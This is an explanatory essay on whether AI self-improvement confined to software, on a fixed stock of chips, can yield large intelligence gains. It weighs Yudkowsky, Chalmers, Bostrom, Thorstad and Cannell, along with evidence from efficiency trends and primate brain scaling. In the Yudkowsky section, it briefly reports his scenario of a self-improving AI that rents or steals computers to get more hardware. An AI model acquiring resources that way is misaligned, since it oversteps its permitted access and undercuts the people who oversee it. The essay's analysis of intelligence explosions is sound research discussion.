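# Can Self-Improvement Confined to Software Produce Large Gains in Intelligence?

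## What counts as software, and what the question asks

In software-only self-improvement, an AI system, or many copies of one, makes its successors better while the stock of computer chips stays constant. The AI can rewrite code, invent new ways of learning and produce its own training material, but it cannot buy chips, build power stations or acquire a robot body. Researchers disagree about how much more intelligent an AI could become under that restriction, partly because they disagree about biology. Evolution, the one process known to have produced human intelligence, had no such restriction. It enlarged the brain and lengthened childhood while also changing how brains learn. An AI with a fixed number of chips may soon get stuck if most of the gain in intelligence came from brain size, but it may improve much further if most of the gain came from better learning or from what people teach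 each other after birth.

### How an AI model is made

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first choose an architecture, the plan for which numbers feed into which, and this choice matters a good deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on where the gains in language models came from, attributes a huge improvement to the switch in 2017–2018 from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use.

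Training then sets the weights. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In the first, pretraining, the network predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Developers track the loss, a number that measures how well the model compresses the information in text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

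A model's weights usually don't change after training. Running the trained model is called inference. Developers also add code around the model, such as a search tool, a store of notes, or a loop that lets the model run a program and read the result. A model is frozen if its weights stay the same while this surrounding code changes.

Software means the code, architecture, learning algorithm, trained weights, generated training data, tools around the model, and anything else that can change without new machines. Hardware, or compute, means the chips and the calculations, memory and communication they provide. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and also count better management of research as a software advance.

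Even with fixed hardware, the total amount of computation keeps growing, because the same chips go on calculating day after day. Their owner has to divide each day's computation among training runs, experiments and running finished models. A technique can therefore be pure software and still use a lot of computation. One example is letting a model work longer on a problem before it answers, which had become widespread among developers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This needs no new machines, but it leaves less computation for other work. According to the same report, developers routinely use AI to write training code, generate training data and design hardware. A new chip design falls outside the software-only question, because it makes no difference until a factory produces the chip.

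Data is hard to classify. A model can attempt mathematics problems and learn from checked answers entirely within a data centre. But Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world, which requires laboratories.

### The brain beside the machine

We can try the same sorting on a human being. Some of what evolution varied has no software counterpart, and these are the non-software factors: the amount of physical machinery, its energy supply, the body, and the time an animal spends in the world. A person's learned software is at the other end. It consists of the language, literacy, number systems, methods and knowledge that come from other people rather than from genes.

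| In a human | Nearest counterpart in an AI | Can the AI change it on fixed chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons (about 86 billion) | Calculating power and memory of the chips | No |
| Energy supply (about 20 watts for the brain) | Electricity supply | No |
| Body, hands and senses | Robots, sensors, laboratory equipment | No |
| Length of childhood | Time spent training and gathering experience | Partly: it can learn more from each hour, but it cannot hurry events outside the computer |
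| Wiring and learning rules set by genes | Architecture and learning algorithm | Yes |
| Language and knowledge learned from others | Trained weights, training data, written tools | Yes, except for facts that need new observations |

The comparison is least reliable for wiring. A brain's connections are tissue that takes up room in the skull and uses energy, so a species that evolves a different pattern of connections also changes its physical machinery, and this takes many generations. In an AI, the pattern is information in memory, and the same chips can run many different patterns. An engineer can rewrite it, copy the new version to other machines and restore the old one if the change was a mistake. Evidence that evolution gained a lot by rewiring brains would therefore be encouraging for an AI that can change only its software, even though the change in animals was physical.

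Brain size has no exact counterpart in AI either. A bigger brain has more neurons, but a developer can put more weights into a network on the same chips, up to the limit of their memory, by accepting slower answers or fewer copies running at once. Brain size therefore corresponds partly to fixed hardware and partly to a setting in a program. What a person learns is stored in that person's synapses, and the next person has to learn it again, whereas a trained network's weights are a file that can be copied.

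### How to measure a software gain

The most common measure is training efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories. By 2019, developers could do this with 44 times less computation than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times better over the same period.

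Hernandez and Brown observed that gains in physical compute and software efficiency multiply. A budget that bought 11 times as many calculations, each used 44 times as efficiently, would have bought the equivalent of roughly 480 times the original training. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a tenfold efficiency gain counts as much as ten times the chips. In the software-only case, only software efficiency can increase.

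Inference efficiency is how little computation it takes to *run* a model of a given ability. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running language models at a given level has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that, so the figures overstate the software gain. With a fixed set of chips, better inference efficiency allows more copies of a model to run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided expert-level models need no more computation to run than today's. Halving the computation per token would double that number.

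Sorting photographs is too narrow a test for models that write programs and prove theorems, and harder tests go out of date within months or a few years as models reach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting many tests on one scale. They give each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assume that the score depends on the gap between them, following an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. They fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A plain-language account by the research organisation Epoch AI, also called *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compares the method to chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. Epoch AI also runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

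To separate software from compute they used a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the computation used in training, k measures how much capability extra computation adds, and b represents the quality of the software. They estimated k from families of models that share one training recipe but differ in the computation used, and got 0.168 on average. Using this k, they found that b had been rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Each year, ln(F) can therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, without changing a model's capability, C. Since e to the power 1.77 is about 6, developers need about a sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

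Chan and colleagues express the same result as a doubling of training efficiency about every 4.5 months, which is about a 6.3-fold gain per year (2^(12/4.5)). That is much faster than the 16-month doubling of the 2010s, although the earlier figure is for image classifiers and this one is for language models, so they are not strictly comparable.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. It depends heavily on k, which comes from twelve models in three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. One family alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, and another implies 20. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no software progress.

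*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate. It found that the training compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A reader replied on LessWrong that most of this result comes from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Measuring later models against such inefficient ones exaggerates the progress. This is a good objection, and sixfold remains the more sensible central figure.

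Some evidence suggests that software has mattered more lately. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best index scores to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. That trend reflects growing compute as well as software. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave more direct testimony in December 2026. He said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just more compute, and that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. However, none of this progress was made with a fixed supply of chips, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements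 that help only in large training runs.

### Why efficiency is not intelligence

In the equation above, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a sixfold gain in efficiency adds a modest amount to a model's capability rather than multiplying it by six. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of software progress at fixed training compute adds about 0.3 units on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. With compute growing as well, the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By their formula, a gain of 0.3 units makes the tasks a model can complete about three times longer, measured by the time a person would need.

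A rule of thumb gives a similar result. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about 1,000 times more effective compute. At a sixfold gain each year, software alone would take nearly four years to provide that increase. This assumes the pace would hold without new chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

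Efficiency is also different from intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that several recent models of runaway AI progress track only computational efficiency. In those models, the AI workforce grows as efficiency rises, but the individual workers don't become more intelligent. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its intelligence directly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh doing old tasks more efficiently against doing new ones, and that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

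Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, can miss gains in capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, citing figures from Kaplan's article, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. Reinforcement learning made much of the difference. It uses compute too, so these are not clear examples of software gains without extra compute, but anyone measuring only pretraining efficiency would have missed them.

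### From Good's machine to the software-only question

The idea of an AI that improves AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

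This argument does not limit the improvement to software. Some early mathematical versions relied on hardware improvements. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001 and uses it both for an AI that edits its own files and for one that builds a new system from scratch.

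Davidson and colleagues separate three feedback loops that Good's argument treats as one. AI can improve AI software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chip factories. The delays differ widely because training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of newly designed chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The software-only question is whether the first loop can produce large gains in intelligence without the other two.

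Most recent work on that question is about speed. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with hardware and human labour held fixed, and whether one happens depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find as the AI workforce grows. The question of large gains is wider, because software progress might produce them over twenty years without ever accelerating, or might accelerate sharply and reach a limit within months.

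### Three answers

On one view, software alone can take an AI very far, because there are much better ways of learning and thinking than those that present systems or human brains use. On another, an AI will not get far without more hardware, because evolution's largest gains came from building bigger brains. On a third, an AI could go far but only slowly, because intelligence is mostly culture, which accumulates over time as people learn from one another and from the world.

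There is no direct evidence of how AI researchers divide among these. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the nearest evidence, and is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The questions were about automating AI research in general, with no condition that the chips stay fixed. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the transcripts included technical doubts about *explosive* growth.

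Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Neither explanation settles who is right, and the results cannot be generalized to the whole field because Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random and held the interviews before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

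The obstacles that participants named are more useful than the head count. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Data came up as a limit in five interviews, and one company scientist said that it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you", which is close to the third view. Compute came up in eleven interviews. Some of these participants saw it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, but that solution is unavailable to an AI confined to software.

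## The view that software alone can take an AI very far

The best-known argument for this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. His essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human thought as two kinds of optimisation, meaning a process that finds the rare useful designs among vast numbers of useless ones. Almost any arrangement of a car's parts would be unable to travel, so whatever produced the car must have been good at searching.

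Yudkowsky separates the things a process designs from the process that does the designing. Natural selection produced the complicated anatomy of cats through mutation, recombination and reproduction, a simple procedure that its products hardly ever changed. The few exceptions included cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, and biologists divide the history of life by them. Human invention is similar. Farming, writing and science each made later discoveries easier, but the people making discoveries today have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compares both processes to a search that leaps from island to island while "the jumper doesn't change its legs".

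If an AI could rewrite its own methods of learning and reasoning, each improvement would go into the part of the system that looks for the next one. The AI could not change the laws of physics or, with fixed hardware, its chips, but on Yudkowsky's account the program does the searching, and the AI could change all of the program. A weak AI would still make no progress, like a chimpanzee that tried to redesign its own brain.

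The essay admits that this is reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. The argument gives a reason AI progress might not look like the history of life or of the economy, but it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from each rewrite, which could be a lot or almost nothing.

### What human evolution suggests about the returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, addressed that question using a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly only because its growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

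An AI's k is the new ability it gains for each unit of ability it uses to improve itself. If k is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and progress gradually stops. If k is well above 1 and the AI can use its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, progress explodes.

The usual reason to expect self-improvement to fizzle is that many computing problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. Ho and colleagues found a relation of this kind between training compute and capability. Yudkowsky replies that the evolution of hominids, the group of species that includes humans and their extinct relatives, didn't follow this pattern. Natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout mammalian history. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8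 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

The hardware did not grow exponentially either. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference between the two species lies in the algorithms the brain runs. He argues that if size alone had been enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence sooner, because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. An AI would have a further advantage because it could use each gain straight away in its search for the next, whereas *Homo erectus* did not help to design the mutations that led to *Homo sapiens*.

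The fossil intervals are weak evidence by themselves, since nobody has measured how much more intelligent each species was than the last. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem and relies instead on preserved tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes, which he thinks suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. Selection may also have favoured intelligence increasingly strongly as hominids came to rely on it to compete. In that case, later intervals would have involved stronger selection for intelligence than earlier ones of similar length.

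His reply uses a result from population genetics. In a population of N animals, a mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750 generations. So if improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller benefits, evolution would have nearly stopped.

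This is a good argument, but it uses number of offspring as the measure of benefit. When animals compete for mates, a slightly cleverer animal can have many more offspring than its rivals, and Yudkowsky concedes that we would learn little about AI from benefits of this sort.

The claim that the difference is mostly algorithmic has weaker support. Yudkowsky infers it from the pace of evolution rather than from comparing the brains themselves, and he grants that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex. People who attribute most of the difference to hardware start from the same observation.

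Yudkowsky's account of why brains grew also creates a difficulty for an AI with fixed chips. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Hominid brains got bigger even though a more efficient brain algorithm could have allowed the same thinking with a smaller brain that used less energy. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Brain software and hardware improved together, each raising the value of the other, whereas an AI confined to software could improve only its algorithms.

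Yudkowsky's own scenario also involves hardware gains. His AI rents or steals computers when it can, and he concedes in a footnote that its internal code changes will eventually hit a ceiling. He expects it to be clever enough by then to get more hardware by other means. So he can be cited for the claim that software can produce large early gains, but not for the claim that it can substitute for everything else.

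A different objection is that humans may have gained most of their advantage by crossing a threshold once. Once people could pass on knowledge through language, they could build on one another's work, and no AI can invent language a second time. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has passed all of them. For example, people can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another, but an AI might be able to.

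### Methods that leave room for improvement

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether the method that first produces human-level AI will be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because there is no obvious way to do it better and get geniuses. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, because a more exact simulation is no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer.

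Developers make today's AI by machine learning, so this part of the argument has held up well. However, learning for longer takes more computation. An AI with fixed chips can get that computation only by waiting or by taking chips away from other work, so it has to rely mainly on better algorithms.

Chalmers's argument that slightly superhuman AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the AI is more than 100 times as intelligent as it was at the start. But Chalmers also considers the possibility that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations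 to reach vastly superhuman AI, but whether it does is an empirical question.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough to start the process, if good programmers can build better ones. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. An AI confined to software might therefore become superb at writing code but remain much weaker at biology, where progress may depend on laboratory results.

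### Effort and resistance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same uncertainty as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Once the AI does the work itself, optimisation power rises as the AI gets more intelligent. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimisation power, the AI keeps improving at a constant rate.

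Growth is more dramatic in Bostrom's own model. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) reports that intelligence in the model doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. For that to happen, either recalcitrance must fall as the AI improves or optimisation power must rise faster than intelligence.

Thorstad expects the opposite, because in most fields good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one. Thorstad also warns against extending a rising curve, citing a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026.

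These objections are stronger against Bostrom's timetable than against large gains in general. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he treats as too slow for an explosion. A thousandfold increase would still be an enormous gain, if the doubling could continue for that long on fixed hardware.

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is now much weaker. He suggested that an AI might pass a threshold in reading ability and suddenly be able to learn from the whole internet. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, replied that earlier AIs that read less well would already have used this material. That is roughly what happened, since language models already train on internet text. Chan and colleagues say the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even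 the current pace of progress after 2028.

### Spare hardware

How much an AI can do without new chips also depends on how many chips there are when it arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, looked at what follows if software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), contrasts two cases. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will probably use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. The supply of new chips will then limit progress. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving for years while researchers look for the right algorithms. When they find them, there will be a "hardware overhang", with enough computing power to run many copies of the AI or a very fast version of it. Salamon (2011)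 made a similar argument based on the speed of software and the ease of copying it.

Sandberg's reason for suspecting that software is the obstacle counts against this conclusion. After 1970, hardware capacity grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but AI didn't improve nearly as much. He suggests that research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. A million copies of an AI would face the same problem. Spare hardware would therefore help more by making each copy think faster than by only adding copies.

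Today's AI doesn't fit neatly into either case, because hardware can be scarce while a developer is building a model and plentiful as soon as it is finished. Training a leading model takes a great many chips for months, but running one copy takes very few. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies.

### Millions of researchers on existing chips

The modern form of the argument starts with an AI that can do every task in AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine such an AI and hold hardware constant from then on. They argue that its developer could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that the automated researchers would produce better successors. Their argument requires only ordinary software progress that feeds back into itself,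 not a sudden breakthrough. They think this could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months.

Chan and colleagues make the same case with newer evidence. They emphasise that a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, without waiting for new chips or factories. Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, they expect a fully automated workforce to grow a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

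They start from their estimate of about 20 million researcher-equivalents, which assumes that one researcher's day of work takes 500,000 of OpenAI's 10 trillion daily tokens. The number could be as low as 2 million if a day of work takes 5 million tokens, or as high as 200 million if it takes 50,000.

The weak point is the figure of 500,000 tokens, which is the average that models produced in test runs rather than the amount a model would need to match a good researcher's day. When Eth and Davidson wrote, AI systems could beat human experts at some research tasks with a two-hour limit, but the humans did better with more time. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, although they still fail at some. Expert work might also need larger models or much longer chains of reasoning. The developer also needs computation for customers,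 experiments and training, so it can't use all of it to run AI researchers.

The estimate remains large under much harsher assumptions. If a day of expert work takes 50 million tokens, ten times the top of the range, and nine-tenths of the computation goes to other uses, the rest could still do the work of 20,000 researchers, more than the thousands who work on research at the leading companies. The exact number is very uncertain, but AI that could do expert research at anything like today's running costs would greatly enlarge the research workforce.

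It's less clear how much this would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That is plausible, but ten times more researchers might help much less. The first researchers presumably work on the most promising ideas, and later ones may repeat their work or have to wait for results. With fixed hardware, they also have to share the same chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but they think AI could find ways around both.

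Their own account of recent AI history gives some reason for doubt. They describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, with some changes in detail. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, but GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. An AI with fixed chips would need another source for leaps of that size.

### Improving something as clever as yourself

Tomasik doubts that anything special happens when an AI begins to improve itself. People already understand and rewrite the code of AI systems to improve them. Improving something much less intelligent than yourself is usually easier than improving your equal, so progress should be fastest while humans are working on simpler machines. Once the AI takes over the work, it has to improve itself without help from a cleverer designer. Tomasik compares this to business, where a company that is catching up can study the market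 leader's products, but the leader has nobody to copy.

Evolution shows that a designer doesn't have to be more intelligent than what it designs, since natural selection produced the human brain even though it has no foresight and can't understand computer science. However, evolution relied on an immense number of trials. Yudkowsky cites an estimate of between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. No AI could run that many experiments on a fixed set of chips, so it would have to search far more cleverly than evolution did.

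Human engineers do search more cleverly, and results in AI research are often quick to check. A researcher can try a new training method on a small model and see whether it scores better, without fully understanding why. An AI could do the same to improve a model as clever as itself, as long as small tests are a good guide to what works in a large model.

Tomasik thinks the speed and number of AIs make a stronger case for an intelligence explosion than self-improvement does. Even if each advance takes more thought than the last, an AI might do that thinking very quickly. If it thought 10,000 times faster than a person, it could do a year of human thinking in under an hour, and there could be many copies of it. Tomasik also mentions economist Robin Hanson's argument that faster minds might raise output once without making it grow faster from then on.

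Better software could increase the number of automated researchers without new chips. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run image-recognition systems at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. The same gain in a research model would let the same chips run 18 million automated researchers instead of one million. But the larger group would probably face harder problems than the first million did, and it would still have to wait three months to test any idea that needs a three-month training run.

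## The view that better hardware did most of evolution's work

Yudkowsky inferred from the pace of evolution that better algorithms account for most of the gap between chimpanzees and people. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who founded the computing company Vast.ai, thinks the gap comes almost entirely from scale. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that grew larger and trained for longer. He estimates that a brain about three times larger and a childhood about three times longer, plus small adjustments to the design, gave a growing human about ten times as much computation to learn with. He thinks this was enough for language to appear, and language then let people pool what they knew.

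*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an earlier essay by Cannell, describes the mind as a general-purpose learning system that gets most of its abilities from experience. Many evolutionary psychologists instead describe it as a collection of specialised mechanisms that natural selection built one by one. Cannell thinks good learning algorithms are fairly easy to find, because evolution arrived at similar ones in several lineages and researchers had worked out much of the same approach by the 1990s. On this view, what a learning system achieves depends mainly on how much computation goes into training it.

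If this view is right, an AI confined to software would struggle to make large gains in intelligence, because it could improve only its learning algorithm, and evolution hardly changed the brain's learning algorithm between apes and humans.

### Counting neurons

Much of the evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a quick way to count brain cells with her colleague Roberto Lent. Researchers cut a brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are spread evenly, dye them, and count them in a few tiny samples under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so scaling up from the samples gives the total number of cells in the block. An antibody that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons shows what share of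 the cells are neurons.

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found that brains follow different rules in different groups of animals:

brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^a

The exponent a is about 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. Having ten times as many neurons therefore makes a rodent brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. Rodent neurons get bigger as their number grows, while primate neurons stay about the same size. By the rodent rule, a brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh 35 kilograms.

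She worked out the primate rule without using any human data, then used it to predict what a 1.5-kilogram primate brain should contain.

| | Predicted for a rodent | Predicted for a primate | Found in humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cortex as a share of brain mass | 77% | 94% | 82% |

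The total number of neurons in the human brain is within about 7% of the prediction. The cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, fits less well. It has about a third fewer neurons than the primate rule predicts for a brain of this size.

Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas have 33 billion. Humans have about three times as many as either. The ape figures are predictions from the primate scaling rule rather than full counts, but *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules* (Herculano-Houzel and Kaas, 2011) supports applying that rule to great apes.

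The human figure is less certain than its fame suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely 2024) points out that it comes from the brains of four men, and a sample that small is compatible with an average from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. If chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, the full range of 61 to 99 billion gives humans between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many. For the comparison with AI, the exact multiple matters less than the fact that it is small.

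A bigger weakness is that cell counts don't measure how the cells connect or what they compute. Two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. Herculano-Houzel accepts that the relative sizes of cortical areas and the wiring of the prefrontal cortex may also matter. Her results are good evidence that the human brain grew by the ordinary primate rule, but they can't rule out an improvement in its algorithms.

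### Energy and childhood

Even if more neurons are useful, other apes may not have evolved them because of the food they require. According to the 2013 chapter, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in every species measured so far, whatever the size of the neurons. A human brain therefore needs about 516 kilocalories a day, roughly a quarter of the body's supply. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) puts the share nearer 20%, compared with 2 to 10% in other vertebrates.

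A human ancestor with a brain the size of an orangutan's would have needed another 360 kilocalories a day to support 60 billion more neurons, which is a lot for an animal living on raw plants. Gorillas already eat for about eight hours a day. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) argues that great apes could support a large body or a large number of neurons, but not both. Cooking may have removed this limit for humans, because cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat. An AI with a fixed electricity supply can't increase its energy intake, but it can use its electricity more efficiently.

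Cannell's threefold increase in childhood is less well supported than his threefold increase in brain size. Female chimpanzees usually first give birth at about 13 or 14, and women in hunter-gatherer societies at about 19, a ratio of about 1.4. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) gives an even smaller difference before birth, with 35 weeks of development for chimpanzees and 38 for humans. Multiplying 3 by 1.4 gives a little over four times as much computation during childhood, rather than ten. People keep learning long after they are old enough to have children, so tenfold isn't absurd, but it looks like the upper end of a plausible range.

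### Brain size and test scores

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (2020) reports that estimates of the correlation have fallen, from 0.33 in an early analysis of 24 brain-scanning studies to 0.24 in a later one with 148 samples and 0.19 in a large single study. Part of the decline may be because researchers publish strong results more often than weak ones. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and again found a positive correlation, though its size depends on the method of analysis.

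Good food or a prosperous home might produce both bigger brains and better scores. Researchers can check this using genes, because chance determines which of their parents' gene variants children inherit. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length, associates with intelligence* (2021) found better test performance among people with genetic variants for a larger head in infancy. Variants for higher birth weight or length had no such effect, so the benefit probably comes from the brain rather than from general growth. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* (2019) found that children in the Soviet Union with larger skulls went further in education, even after adjusting for height and social background.

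Comparing siblings is another good test, because they grow up in the same home. Herculano-Houzel cites a study from 2000 that found no significant correlation between brain size and intelligence within families. Much larger sibling studies since then have found a correlation of just under 0.2, so the early result was probably due to a small sample.

Brain size therefore seems to have a real but small effect on test scores. This tells us little about the step from apes to humans, since brains vary far less within our species than between species. It isn't even clear that people with bigger brains have more neurons. Of the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest.

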